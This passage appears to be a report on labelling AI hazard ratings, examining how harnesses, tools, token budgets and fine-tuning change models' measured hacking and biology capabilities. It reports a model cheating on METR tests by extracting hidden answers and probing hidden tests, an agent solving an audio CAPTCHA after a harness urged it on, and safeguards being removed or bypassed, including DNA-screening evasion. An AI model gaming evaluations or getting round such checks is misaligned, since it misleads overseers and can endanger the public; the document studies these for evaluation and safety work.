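> This product passes flagged hacking requests to Claude Opus 4.8, which succeeded in 9% of attempts on the same test. It is much more dangerous if someone bypasses or removes the safeguards.

The model label is for decisions that must still be sound if the safeguards fail. A developer would use it to decide how closely to guard the weights, whether to publish them and whom to trust with a version that has no safeguards. A government could use it to plan for theft of the weights.

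The product label is for people choosing and using the product. A school could see what Fable 5 is likely to give its pupils, and a security company could see that it needs to apply for access to Mythos 5 instead. A hospital would need both the product label and the model label, because its purchasing department wants to know how the product behaves and its security team has to prepare for attackers who have obtained the model without safeguards.

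The product label needs a date because the safeguards can change while the name stays the same. At launch, Fable 5 handed almost all biology questions to another model. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a retrained classifier that cut these handovers by about 85%, mainly by letting through everyday health and educational questions. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design were still handed over, by then to Opus 5. A product label from June would have been out of date, although the model label would still have been right.

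Labelling the deployed system also depends on the seller disclosing every safeguard that matters. The day after Fable 5 launched, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noticed one that users would not have seen. He quoted Anthropic's plan to make the model less effective at helping to build competing advanced models, without telling the user or switching to another model. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. By 11 June it had dropped the hidden measure and was handing these requests to an Opus model instead.

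Anthropic's later documents come closer to a pair of labels. The September system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has separate cyber sections on what the model can do, which requests the safeguards block and how well those safeguards resist attack. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) confirms that the company still offers one model under two names.

A seller with two labels will be tempted to advertise only the milder one. The last sentence of the specimen product label is there for this reason. It serves the same purpose as the phrase H206 on a wetted explosive, which warns that the risk of explosion increases if the desensitising agent is reduced.

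## How far tools and harness change the result

A hazard label can safely leave out the harness only if the harness has little effect, or the same effect on every model. If a better harness lifted all models by the same amount, the ratings would still rank them correctly, and a reader with a better harness could adjust the ratings upwards. In one large family of chemical reactions, the effects of the two partners combine in nearly this way.

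### When one number is enough

In 1994 the chemists Herbert Mayr and Matthias Patz proposed an equation for reactions between a nucleophile, which supplies a pair of electrons for a new bond, and an electrophile, which accepts them:

log k = s(N + E)

Here k is the rate constant at 20 °C, in litres per mole per second, and the logarithm is to base 10. E measures the electrophile's strength, N measures the nucleophile's strength in a given solvent, and s measures how sharply the nucleophile's reaction rate changes with the electrophile. Chemists work out E, N and s from reference reactions and use them to predict rates for pairs that nobody has mixed yet.

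Suppose a nucleophile with N = 15 and s = 0.7 reacts with an electrophile with E = −10. Then log k = 0.7 × (15 − 10) = 3.5, so k is about 3,200. With a weaker electrophile, E = −12, log k is 2.1 and k is about 130, so the reaction is 25 times slower.

The electrophile with the higher E reacts faster with any nucleophile, because s is always positive. A chemist can therefore rank electrophiles by strength using E alone, without naming a nucleophile. Ranking nucleophiles takes two numbers, N and s, and the order can depend on the electrophile. With an electrophile of E = −10, a nucleophile with N = 15 and s = 0.6 reacts more slowly than one with N = 14 and s = 0.9 (log k is 3.0 against 3.6). With an electrophile of E = −13, the first nucleophile reacts faster (1.2 against 0.9).

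The equation still applies at only one temperature, and each value of N is for a particular solvent. Its predictions are usually right to within a factor of 10 to 100, which is good for rates that span about forty powers of ten. They are less reliable for bulky molecules, because the rate then depends on how the two particular molecules fit together.

For AI, the simplest version would give each model a number m and each harness a number h, and add them. Adding success rates directly would soon take some of them above 100%, so statisticians use the log-odds instead:

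ln(p / (1 − p)) = m + h

where p is the chance of success. A 50% chance has log-odds of 0, and a 73% chance has log-odds of about 1. If this equation held, m alone would rank the models in every harness. Testers can check it, because a change of harness should then move every model's log-odds by the same amount. If the change helps one model and hurts another, there is an interaction, and a single number per model can't be right for all harnesses.

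### Two models that swap places

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, collected the scores needed for such a check. They paired five models with four harnesses on three sets of tasks, and added OpenAI's Codex with GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, which made 66 configurations. One set was 63 difficult command-line tasks from the Terminal-Bench 4 benchmark. A model has up to eight hours for each task and either solves it or fails. The table gives the number of tasks solved.

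| Model | OpenHands | DeepSeek Harness | PI | openJiuwen | Codex or Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 36 | 22 | 19 | 26 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 31 | 33 | 38 | 34 | 35 |
| GLM-5.3 | 26 | 27 | 20 | 26 | – |
| Kimi K3 | 7 | 11 | 7 | 18 | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 | – |

In OpenHands, Claude solved 36 tasks and failed 27, so its log-odds of success were ln(36/27) = 0.29. In PI they were ln(19/44) = −0.84, a change of about −1.13. Astra's log-odds went from ln(31/32) = −0.03 to ln(38/25) = 0.42, a change of about +0.45. If model and harness had additive effects on the log-odds, the two changes would be equal. They differ by 1.58, so switching from OpenHands to PI multiplied Astra's odds of success, relative to Claude's, by almost five.

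Luck probably doesn't explain all of this. Li and colleagues counted one run per task and didn't measure how much repeat runs would vary. A rough calculation that treats the tasks as independent gives the 1.58 a standard error of about 0.52, which puts it three standard errors from zero. This overstates the evidence a little, because these two harnesses are the pair with the widest contrast. But Claude's lead in OpenHands is only five tasks, and a rerun could easily erase it. The evidence that the harness changes the gap between these models is therefore much stronger than the evidence that Claude is really better in OpenHands.

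Li and colleagues read through records of the runs to find out why some pairs fit badly. In one task, from another of the three sets, Kimi K3 had to move some text in a picture using GIMP, an image editor. In both PI and openJiuwen it wrote a command that left GIMP waiting for input indefinitely. PI puts no time limit on commands by default, so Kimi received nothing more and the run ended at the 40-minute deadline. openJiuwen stopped the command after five minutes and returned a time-out message. Kimi then worked out that its script never told GIMP to quit, checked the picture and finished the task in 11 minutes. (It had some luck, since the stuck command had already saved the picture.)

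Astra needs this help less often because it sets its own time limit on more than half of its commands in PI, so the same missing feature can affect one model much more than another. Kimi also tends to leave out a required part of an edit command. OpenHands ends a run after the same action fails repeatedly, and this cut short 55 runs across the three sets, 48 of them Kimi's. Kimi avoided the mistake in openJiuwen, which has separate tools for writing and editing files.

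Some of the differences reflect how a harness handles interruptions more than how well it suits the model. Connection errors with the model's provider cut off turns in 25 of Kimi's 62 recorded PI runs on Terminal-Bench. Li and colleagues scored these runs as failures because other harnesses cope with interruptions better, but an attacker would just restart them.

Claude, Astra and GLM-5.3 also beat Kimi and DeepSeek V4 Pro with every harness in the table. Kimi's best result, 18, is below the worst result for any of the top three, 19. Changing the harness could reorder models of similar strength, but it couldn't make a weak model perform as well as a strong one.

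OpenAI used its own harness, Codex, for the expert-led attacks behind Astra's "Critical" rating. Astra didn't get its best score in Codex on any of the three sets of tasks, although it came within five points each time. These were ordinary computer tasks, so the attacks might not have gone any better in PI. Still, testers can't assume that a developer's own harness is the strongest one for its model.

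### Why models are harder to rank than model–harness pairs

A leaderboard usually tests each model in only one or two harnesses, so its ranking may not hold in others. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimates how far such rankings can be trusted. Its main data are 29,923 runs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public collection of agent test results. The runs cover nine benchmarks, 13 harnesses and 54 models (one network at two effort settings counts as two models).

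Their measure, reliability, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from whatever the reader wants to compare. It runs from 0 to 1. For ranking models on one benchmark it is

reliability = M / (M + T/t + H/h + R/(t × h))

M is the variance from lasting differences between models. T is the variance from some models being better at particular tasks, H is the variance from some models being better in particular harnesses, and R is the remaining variance. The number of tasks is t, and the number of harnesses is h. There is no term for a harness that raises every model's score equally, because it can't change the models' order. Mayr's formula, when applied to electrophiles, has no interaction term corresponding to H.

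Adding tasks reduces T/t but not H/h. If M and H are equal and the testers use two harnesses, the reliability can't exceed 1/(1 + ½), or 0.67, however many tasks they add. With ten harnesses, the limit rises to 0.91. Hardy and colleagues put the reliability at 0.148 on Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 web-browsing tasks, and calculated that infinitely many similar tasks would raise it to only 0.153.

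Across the nine benchmarks, the reliability of model rankings ranged from 0.15 to 0.84, while for rankings of model–harness pairs it ranged from 0.94 to 0.99. The figures for pairs are higher partly by definition, because differences due to the harness then count as part of what is being measured, not as error. A company choosing a finished agent can trust a ranking of pairs fairly well, but the same list is often unreliable as a ranking of models once the harness names are removed.

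The estimates are imprecise because each benchmark had only two or three harnesses. Hardy and colleagues also estimated how closely two harnesses would agree on the ranking of the models. On Online-Mind2Web, the estimate was 0.15, but the data were compatible with values from almost 0 to 0.58. On CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, it was 0.85, with a range of 0.63 to 0.95.

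Hazard ratings depend on absolute scores, which in their results were much less reliable than rankings on every benchmark. A harness that adds 15 points to every model's score leaves a leaderboard unchanged but could take several models over a warning line.

Hardy and colleagues also estimate an 84% probability that success on particular tasks varies more between harnesses than between models. Two harnesses can therefore have the same average success rate but solve different tasks. If the tasks are ways into a hospital's network, an attacker who fails with one harness may get in with another that is no better on average.

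Zhang and colleagues argue that, on long tasks with models of similar ability, the harness often accounts for as much variance as the model, or more. They tested three models with three harnesses on 100 programming tasks, with two runs each. The simplest harness had no retries or checks. The fullest one compressed the context, checked the model's work, monitored for loops and could return to an earlier state.

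GLM-5.1 scored 13 points higher in the fullest harness than in the simplest, and the other two models, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6, each gained 8.5. Within any one harness, the best and worst models were at most 5 points apart. By Zhang and colleagues' measure, harness variance was 7.8 times model variance. They also compared each pair of models across each pair of harnesses, and the order reversed in six of the nine comparisons. Some reversals are slight. In the middle harness, Kimi K2.6 beat GPT-5.4 by 59% to 58.5%, a difference of one success in 200 runs.

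The ratio of 7.8 depends heavily on what they chose to test. They picked models that were close together on a leaderboard and built harnesses to differ, and they don't claim that the ratio is universal. Their three-part split of the variance also works on the Terminal-Bench scores above if we leave out Codex and Claude Code, because each ran only one model.

| Scores | Model part | Harness part | Interaction part |
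|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, three similar models, three harnesses | 3% | 88% | 9% |
| Li and colleagues, five models, four harnesses | 88% | 2% | 10% |
| Li and colleagues, the three strongest models only | 48% | 11% | 41% |

The first two rows show nearly opposite results. Li and colleagues included two much weaker models, which makes the model's effect large, and they compared four finished harnesses rather than a bare one and an elaborate one. Whether harness matters more than model therefore depends on which models and harnesses are compared.

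The last row is the most relevant to labels. Among the three strongest models, no harness is much better than the rest on average, but which model does best depends a good deal on the harness. Some of the 41% is luck, perhaps as much as half. A fixed correction such as "add 10 points for a good harness" wouldn't work, because the right correction differs from model to model.

### Why some comparisons find little difference

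Other controlled comparisons have found anything from no clear effect to a 28-point difference. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models in three harnesses on GAIA, a set of questions that require web research, file reading and several steps of reasoning. The simplest harness was ReAct, a loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. The second split the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, with the same model in all three roles. In the third, the model wrote a complete plan before using any tools. The table shows the gap in points between each model's best and worst harness.

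| Model | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

Before collecting any data, Starace predicted that better models would depend less on the harness. That held for the Claude models on the easier questions. On the harder ones, Opus, the strongest of the three, had the largest gap between harnesses, scoring 84% with the planner, actor and rater and 56% with ReAct. If this pattern holds generally, developers can't expect the harness to matter less as models improve, at least on tasks that are still hard for them.

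Two caveats apply to the 28-point gap. The table leaves out runs that hit a software fault affecting only the Claude models. If those runs count as wrong answers, Opus's gap on the harder questions falls to 14 points. ReAct also had different tools from the other two harnesses, with a web browser instead of web search and no text editor. Those two harnesses had identical tools and helped Opus by almost the same amount overall, 1.20 and 1.29 in log-odds. Much of the 28-point gap may therefore come from the tools rather than from how the harness organised the work, which is a reason for a label to name both the tools and the harness.

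With the same tools, the harness changed the result for at least one model. On the easier questions, Haiku got only 23% right when it had to plan first, clearly worse than in the harness with a planner, actor and rater. Gemini got its best result on the harder questions, 86%, in the same plan-first harness.

METR found a much smaller effect from the harness in February 2026. People had asked why it measured time horizons in its own fairly plain harnesses when much more work had gone into Claude Code and Codex. It compared Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, METR's own harness, in which copies of the model suggest actions and vote on them.

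METR resampled its data many times to see how much the outcome depended on the particular tasks. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, which is about even. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so Codex was probably a little worse, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. METR also quadrupled the token budget for Claude Code, and the time horizon barely changed.

Programmers usually check in while Claude Code or Codex works, but nobody did so during METR's tasks. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering to do more work if the user wanted, although there was no user. METR thought modest changes to the two harnesses, such as telling the model not to give up early, might bring moderate gains.

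*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) compares two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, on 50 command-line tasks in three open-source harnesses. The choice of harness affected token use much more than success. For either model, success rates in the best and worst harness were at most 8 points apart. But Qwen used about 28,000 tokens per solved task in Goose and about 1.1 million in OpenCode, roughly 40 times as many. Differences in how the harnesses count tokens may explain part of that gap, though probably not most of it.

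Each of the 50 tasks is worth 2 points, so the 8-point gap is a difference of only four tasks. The data are compatible with a true gap of 0 to 18 points. Vats and Golev also gave all three harnesses largely the same standing instructions, including advice on debugging and testing. This makes the comparison cleaner but removes one of the main ways real harnesses differ.

Much of the disagreement comes from how each group set up and scored its tests. METR looked for tasks where the new harnesses did unusually badly, found that its scoring had rejected some correct answers over stray spaces and line breaks, and corrected those scores. Li and colleagues mostly left the harnesses at their default settings and counted dropped connections as failures. A tester who repairs small faults first will find smaller differences, and the results will be closer to what a determined attacker would get, because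 the attacker repairs those faults too.

Starace's 28 points and METR's near-zero result also measure different things, though neither approach is wrong. The 28 points is the largest of ten gaps, each calculated as the best of three harnesses minus the worst. Such a gap can never be negative, so three equally good harnesses would still show one by chance. METR compared one specialised harness with one plain one for each model, and a difference between two harnesses chosen in advance can be positive or negative.

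For an attacker, cost may matter more than the success rate. Astra's Terminal-Bench runs cost $4.66 per task in PI and $19.94 in DeepSeek Harness. It solved 38 of the 63 tasks in PI and 33 in DeepSeek Harness, so each success cost about $7.70 and $38, respectively. The success rates are only 8 points apart, and a label that gave just those rates would leave out the fivefold difference in cost per success.

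### From ordinary tasks to hazard ratings

Most of these tasks are ordinary work, such as programming, using a computer and answering research questions. The skills overlap with those used in hacking, but none of the scores is a hazard rating. Vats and Golev's set included six security tasks. Two models tried each task with each harness, and only one or two of the twelve tries per harness succeeded, which is too few to show anything about the harness.

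In *BioSecBench-Function*, Wang, Xu and colleagues tested 22 model-harness pairs on 111 problems in which an agent has to interpret real data on viruses, bacteria and toxins, for example to work out whether a new variant escapes an antibody. The problems are about understanding threats rather than creating them, so they are only a rough guide to misuse.

Claude Opus 5 scored higher than the older Opus 4.8 in Claude Code (50% to 37%) but slightly lower in PI (43% to 45%). Wang and colleagues left refusals out of these scores, which raises the average of a model that refuses problems it would have failed. In PI, Opus 4.8 refused about 31% of its attempts and Opus 5 refused about 17%. If refusals count as failures, Opus 5 scores higher in both harnesses.

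Two OpenAI models swap ranks between harnesses even when refusals are counted as failures. GPT-5.5 scored 25% in Codex and 20% in PI, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 21% in Codex and 25% in PI. Each gap is only 4 or 5 points over about 330 runs, so this is weak evidence that the harness's effect on biosecurity tasks depends on the model. Still, a comparison between an old model's rating and a new one's could change with the harness.

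The harness makes less difference on question-and-answer tests. The nonprofit SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol before release with OpenAI's biology filters off. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives the model's score as 68% on World-Class Bio, a test of knowledge that only a handful of specialists hold. That score was with Codex, going by the chart's label, and the model also scored about 68% without it. For two other tests, the summary gives only the scores without Codex, about 54% in virology and 60% in molecular biology.

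That makes sense if the difficulty lies in knowing the answer. A harness can recover from a stuck command, but answering a question about an obscure virus doesn't involve running commands. In SecureBio's tests, refusal training mattered far more than Codex did. In one task, an agent has to get round the screening that companies apply to orders for synthetic DNA. The launch version refused the task outright, while a version that doesn't refuse found a known, though inconvenient, way round one commercial screening system in the large majority of attempts.

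Studies of safe behaviour also suggest that the harness matters more in longer tasks than in question-answering. Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, cites an experiment by Gringras in which the harness explained only 0.5% of the variance in safety scores, which came mostly from question-answering tests. In Huyut's own test, four models acted as assistants in a simulated bank, where they refunded fees and made transfers. One model handled 94% of cases correctly when a second copy of it reviewed each action, but 82% when it had to search for the bank's rules instead of being given them, which moved it from first place among the four models to last. Another model varied by less than 2 points across all five harnesses. The interaction between model and harness just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07), and all four models were moderate in size, so the strongest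 models may behave differently.

A harness can also make a model continue when it would otherwise have stopped. In one of Li and colleagues' tasks, a website asked Astra to prove that it was human. In three harnesses, Astra stopped and asked the user to complete the check. PI and DeepSeek Harness ended the run there. openJiuwen automatically sent two messages telling Astra to keep working, and Astra then installed speech-recognition software, solved the audio version of the puzzle and finished the task. This happened in one task out of 120. Someone writing a label probably wouldn't have thought the automatic message worth mentioning.

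Hazard ratings have only a few levels, so a difference of a few points between harnesses will rarely change a model's rating. OpenAI rated all three GPT-5.6 models "High" for both biology and cybersecurity, although their scores on Wang and colleagues' problems differed. Luna, the weakest, scored 25% and 27% in its two harnesses, and Sol, the strongest, scored 32% and 38%.

A harness rarely moves a model to a higher level, but the chance grows with the number of points it adds. Suppose two levels are 40 points apart on some test, and models' scores are spread evenly between them. A harness that adds 4 points would lift a tenth of the models to the higher level, and one that adds 20 points would lift half. The harness therefore matters most for models near a threshold, where developers' decisions are hardest.

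None of these studies shows a change of harness alone moving a model across a developer's threshold. The researchers weren't looking for such a case, and developers seldom publish the same hazard test in two harnesses. The nearest case is Astra's biology test, where counting refusals as correct raised the score from below OpenAI's warning line to above it, but that was an effect of safeguards.

If a score of 50% on Terminal-Bench triggered a higher hazard rating, Claude would get that rating in the OpenHands harness, with 57%, and Astra would narrowly miss it, with 49%. In each of the other three harnesses that ran both models, Astra would get the higher rating and Claude would not. Two careful laboratories could therefore test the same models on the same tasks and, because they used different harnesses, disagree about which model gets the higher rating.

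A worst-case rating would settle that disagreement by taking each model's best result. Claude's is 57% and Astra's is 60%, so both would get the higher rating. Irregular, the security lab that tested Astra on FrontierCyber, already scores the benchmark this way. Its *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports the success rate from whichever harness did best. The best of several results is usually partly luck, so testers would need to rerun the best-performing harness before relying on its exact score.

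## Whether testing can find the worst case

Each model's best result across several harnesses is the worst case among the setups tested, but an attacker may use a better setup. A worst-case rating is reliable only if testers can reach the strongest performance an attacker could get, or put a sound upper bound on it. The budget is the easiest part of the setup to study, because testers can keep everything else the same and let the model run longer.

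AISI has done this with cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. In one, "The Last Ones", a model has to take over a company's network through an attack that takes 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* plots the average number of steps completed against the tokens used. Seven models each had five or ten attempts with up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and two older models stopped at 10 million. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and took over the whole network in 3 of its 10 attempts, which no model had done before. Claude Opus 4.6 came next with an average of 16 steps.

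In AISI's cyber-range tests, raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, according to OpenAI. The 59% is almost certainly a relative gain, such as from 10 steps to 16, because no model except Mythos Preview averaged more than half of the steps.

A score from a run with a token limit is a lower bound on the score with a higher limit. An attempt that succeeds within 100 million tokens would also have succeeded under a limit of a billion, and some of the failed attempts might have succeeded too. If testers count a task as solved from the first success onwards, the score can level off as the token limit rises, but it can't fall.

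To check whether a curve has levelled off, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measure how steep it still is where testing stops:

slope = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2

The slope is in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, and they treat anything below 1 as weak growth. Suppose a model scores 48% with 50 million tokens and 51% with 100 million. The slope is 3/log₁₀(2), or about 10. If the trend continued, which it might not, the model would score about 61% with a billion tokens.

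By this measure, three of five models were still improving on The Last Ones at 100 million tokens. The other two had levelled off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 probably because it got stuck early, and a later version of Mythos Preview probably because it had already completed most of the steps. On a set of 71 shorter hacking tasks, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens.

### Which tasks a small budget cuts off

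A token limit affects long tasks most. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that models need thousands of tokens for hacking and software tasks that take a skilled person a minute, millions for tasks that take an hour, and billions for tasks that take a week. No model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a laboratory that stopped every attempt at 10 million would have recorded no completions, even for a model that could take over the network with a larger budget.

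When AISI raised the token budget on its shorter hacking tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million, the best models' estimated time horizon at an 80% success rate rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. AISI still uses the lower limit to track progress. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the limit keeps new models comparable with old ones, and that without it the success rates would be too high to calculate a time horizon. The limit suits a standard test, but AISI acknowledges that it understates what the models can do.

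Outside hacking, the effect of a larger budget varies widely. McFadyen and colleagues gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic much more than the usual budget on five other benchmarks.

| Test | Usual budget, in tokens | Largest budget tested | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
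| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two software tests show small gains partly because their usual budgets are already large. HealthBench is different, since every model levelled off within the small usual budget. AISI thinks extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an attack. If so, a small budget is a bigger problem for cybersecurity ratings than for biology tests that consist of questions and answers. (The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, and the gain varied widely between models.)

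### What one success costs

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, an attacker who can keep trying needs 1/0.05 = 20 attempts on average. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that runs on its hacking tasks cost about $10 each on average, with a limit of 50 million tokens. At that price, one success would cost about $200 on average. Half of attackers would succeed within 14 attempts, and about one in twenty would still have no success after 58.

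Testers also need many attempts to rule out a success rate like this. A tester needs 59 failures in a row to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 5%. After only ten, the true rate could still be as high as 26% at the same confidence level.

A case from The Last Ones shows how an average can hide the danger. NIST reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. But in one of its ten attempts, Kimi took over the whole network. That rate implies ten attempts per success, or at most a billion tokens. One success in ten is weak evidence, though, because it is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.3% to 45%, or from about 400 attempts per success to about two.

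A larger token budget also doesn't always reduce the number of tokens needed per success. AISI expects this number to fall at first as the limit rises, because very short attempts hardly ever work, and then to rise as the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million. If every attempt uses its full budget, the short attempts take 2/0.05 = 40 million tokens per success and the long ones take 50/0.30 = 167 million. The model looks six times as capable with the larger budget, but an attacker would need only about a quarter as many tokens per success by making repeated short attempts.

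This calculation assumes that each short attempt has a 5% chance against the attacker's actual target. The 5% could instead be an average over many targets, a few of them easy and the rest impossible with 2 million tokens, no matter how many times the attacker restarts. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so a report should give success rates for individual tasks as well as the average.

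Failed attempts use up tokens, but they can also alert defenders. AISI's ranges leave out this risk because they have no active defenders and don't penalize a model for setting off an alert. A hospital might well notice twenty attempts on its live network, but it would not notice twenty attempts on a copy of its software that an attacker runs at home.

### Retraining a model to make it more dangerous

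Before OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous a hostile user could make the model by training it further. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the study.

OpenAI's researchers assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. Acting as this attacker, they used OpenAI's most effective internal training methods. They first trained the larger version of gpt-oss to stop refusing requests, which eliminated almost all refusals and left its general abilities intact. They then trained it on biology tasks with a web browser, and on hacking challenges from security competitions.

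Overall, the retrained model scored below OpenAI's o3, which was below the "High" level in both fields. In biology it matched or slightly outperformed the best existing open-weight models. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though some of its training targeted that skill. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

A study like this can support an upper bound as well as a lower one. If the testers have better methods and data and more money than the attacker, the attacker probably won't do better than they did. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* calls this "human-bounding elicitation", because it bounds what a human adversary could get out of a model by modifying it or building a harness for it. The bound applies only to the kind of attacker the testers had in mind. A government with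 its own AI laboratory, for instance, could exceed the budget that Wallace and colleagues assumed.

The study also has weaknesses. Wallace and colleagues tested better harnesses for hacking only briefly and found that they added little. AISI's later results make that test the one most worth repeating. They also didn't retrain the rival open-weight models, so the comparison understates what an attacker could already do with those models. OpenAI was judging its own product, although SecureBio ran some of the biology tests and found the retrained model about level with o3.

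Since then, attackers have gained better starting models. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports an AISI comparison of hacking ability, in which open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. A hostile user with a million dollars would now retrain one of these open-weight models instead of gpt-oss. The 2025 result may still be a fair upper limit for gpt-oss, but it is weak evidence about the most dangerous model that someone could download today.

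### AISI's protocol for drawing out capabilities

Few testers have OpenAI's training methods, and most work with prompts, tools and harnesses. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes a checklist the institute drew up in 2025 because its teams' methods were inconsistent and hard to compare. The techniques include prompts that break a task into parts, access to a command line or the internet, and several copies of a model that criticise one another's work.

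Under the protocol, researchers choose a baseline and a type of analysis, then run a pilot study. They report both what worked and what didn't, so that colleagues don't repeat failed approaches. They also fix obvious failures, check that the model is using its tools properly, and try every prompting technique that might help.

AISI uses these experiments to represent attackers who differ in their skill with models, their knowledge of the subject and the computing power they can afford. Each result therefore applies to a particular kind of attacker, much as the gpt-oss study applies to one with a million dollars.

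Testers who try hundreds of prompts can end up with one that works only on the questions they practised on. To avoid this, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends dividing the questions into three sets, and refers readers to AISI's protocol. Testers explore by hand on two to five questions, tune their prompts on a second set, and don't look at the third until the final test. If the result on the exploratory set is far below the developer's published score, the company hosting the model may be running a degraded copy.

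A checklist like this makes the search more thorough and easier to repeat, but it can't show that no better method exists. AISI describes elicitation as "part science, part craft".

### Scores that are too high

Some errors make a model look more capable than it is. METR's estimate for GPT-5.4 more than halved once reviewers removed the successes that came from cheating, and cheating distorted the results for a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, even more. METR (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested in its ReAct harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In other tasks, it used its intermediate submissions to find out what was in a hidden set of tests.

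| How METR treated the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't regard any of these as a robust measurement. Even its usual method can underestimate a model, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to complete it without cheating. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

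Cheating can be relevant evidence for a cybersecurity rating. A model that breaks into the testing software has failed its assigned task, but it has also shown that it can break into some software. Testers would do better to report such a run separately than to include it in the score.

Testers first have to find the runs in which a model cheated. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual review to flag suspicious runs. CAISI, the AI testing centre within NIST, warns that spot checks may miss infrequent cheating and suggests using AI tools to help read the records. The international network recommends cutting off internet access where a task doesn't need it, since models have looked up benchmark answers online.

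Luck can also raise a worst-case score. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of passing each of 100 tasks, whichever of ten harnesses it uses. The best of its ten scores will average about 58%. *The Capability Frontier*, a study of 21 models on 16 benchmarks, corrects for this overestimate and for the underestimate that comes from judging by a single run of a single model.

Some of McFadyen and colleagues' gains also depend on letting a model submit many answers and giving it credit if any of them was right. This added 6 to 17 points over the first answer alone, depending on the benchmark. In runs where the model got no feedback, scores fell on most of the benchmarks when they counted only the first or last answer. An attacker who can see whether a break-in worked gets the full benefit of repeated answers, but someone with ten different answers to a medical question still has to work out which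 one is right.

### How much a model can gain after release

Retesting one model, with its weights fixed, whenever a better harness appeared would give the clearest evidence of what later harnesses add. McFadyen and colleagues' experiment is similar in one respect, because they retrained nothing. Their models had come out between May 2025 and March 2026, and the gains came from larger budgets, repeated answers and compaction, which replaces the early part of a long run with a summary so that the model can continue. All three are simple enough for an attacker to copy.

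OpenAI found that compaction also improved GPT-5.5's results on the company's own cyber ranges. AISI cites research in which techniques applied after training improved performance as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have. METR, however, found no clear gain from moving two models into Claude Code and Codex. None of these experiments tracked a model in the months after its release, so they show that large gains are possible but not how quickly outsiders find them.

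These gains are easy to confuse with gains from further training. In AISI's tests, a later version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3. With so few attempts, that difference could be luck. But the later version also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI concluded that capabilities can jump without a new model release. A label that gives only the model's name would not show such a change, and even the exact version number would not show gains from a better harness.

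These results make it hard to choose a single safety margin. A tester who used the normal token budget and allowed 8 points for a more determined attacker would have allowed too little on Humanity's Last Exam, where the larger budget alone added about 12 points on average. On SWE-Bench Pro, the same allowance would have been far larger than the gain from the extra tokens. A developer therefore needs a separate margin for each test and has reason to retest when methods improve. AISI was already calling repeat evaluations essential in 2024.

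### What a tester can claim

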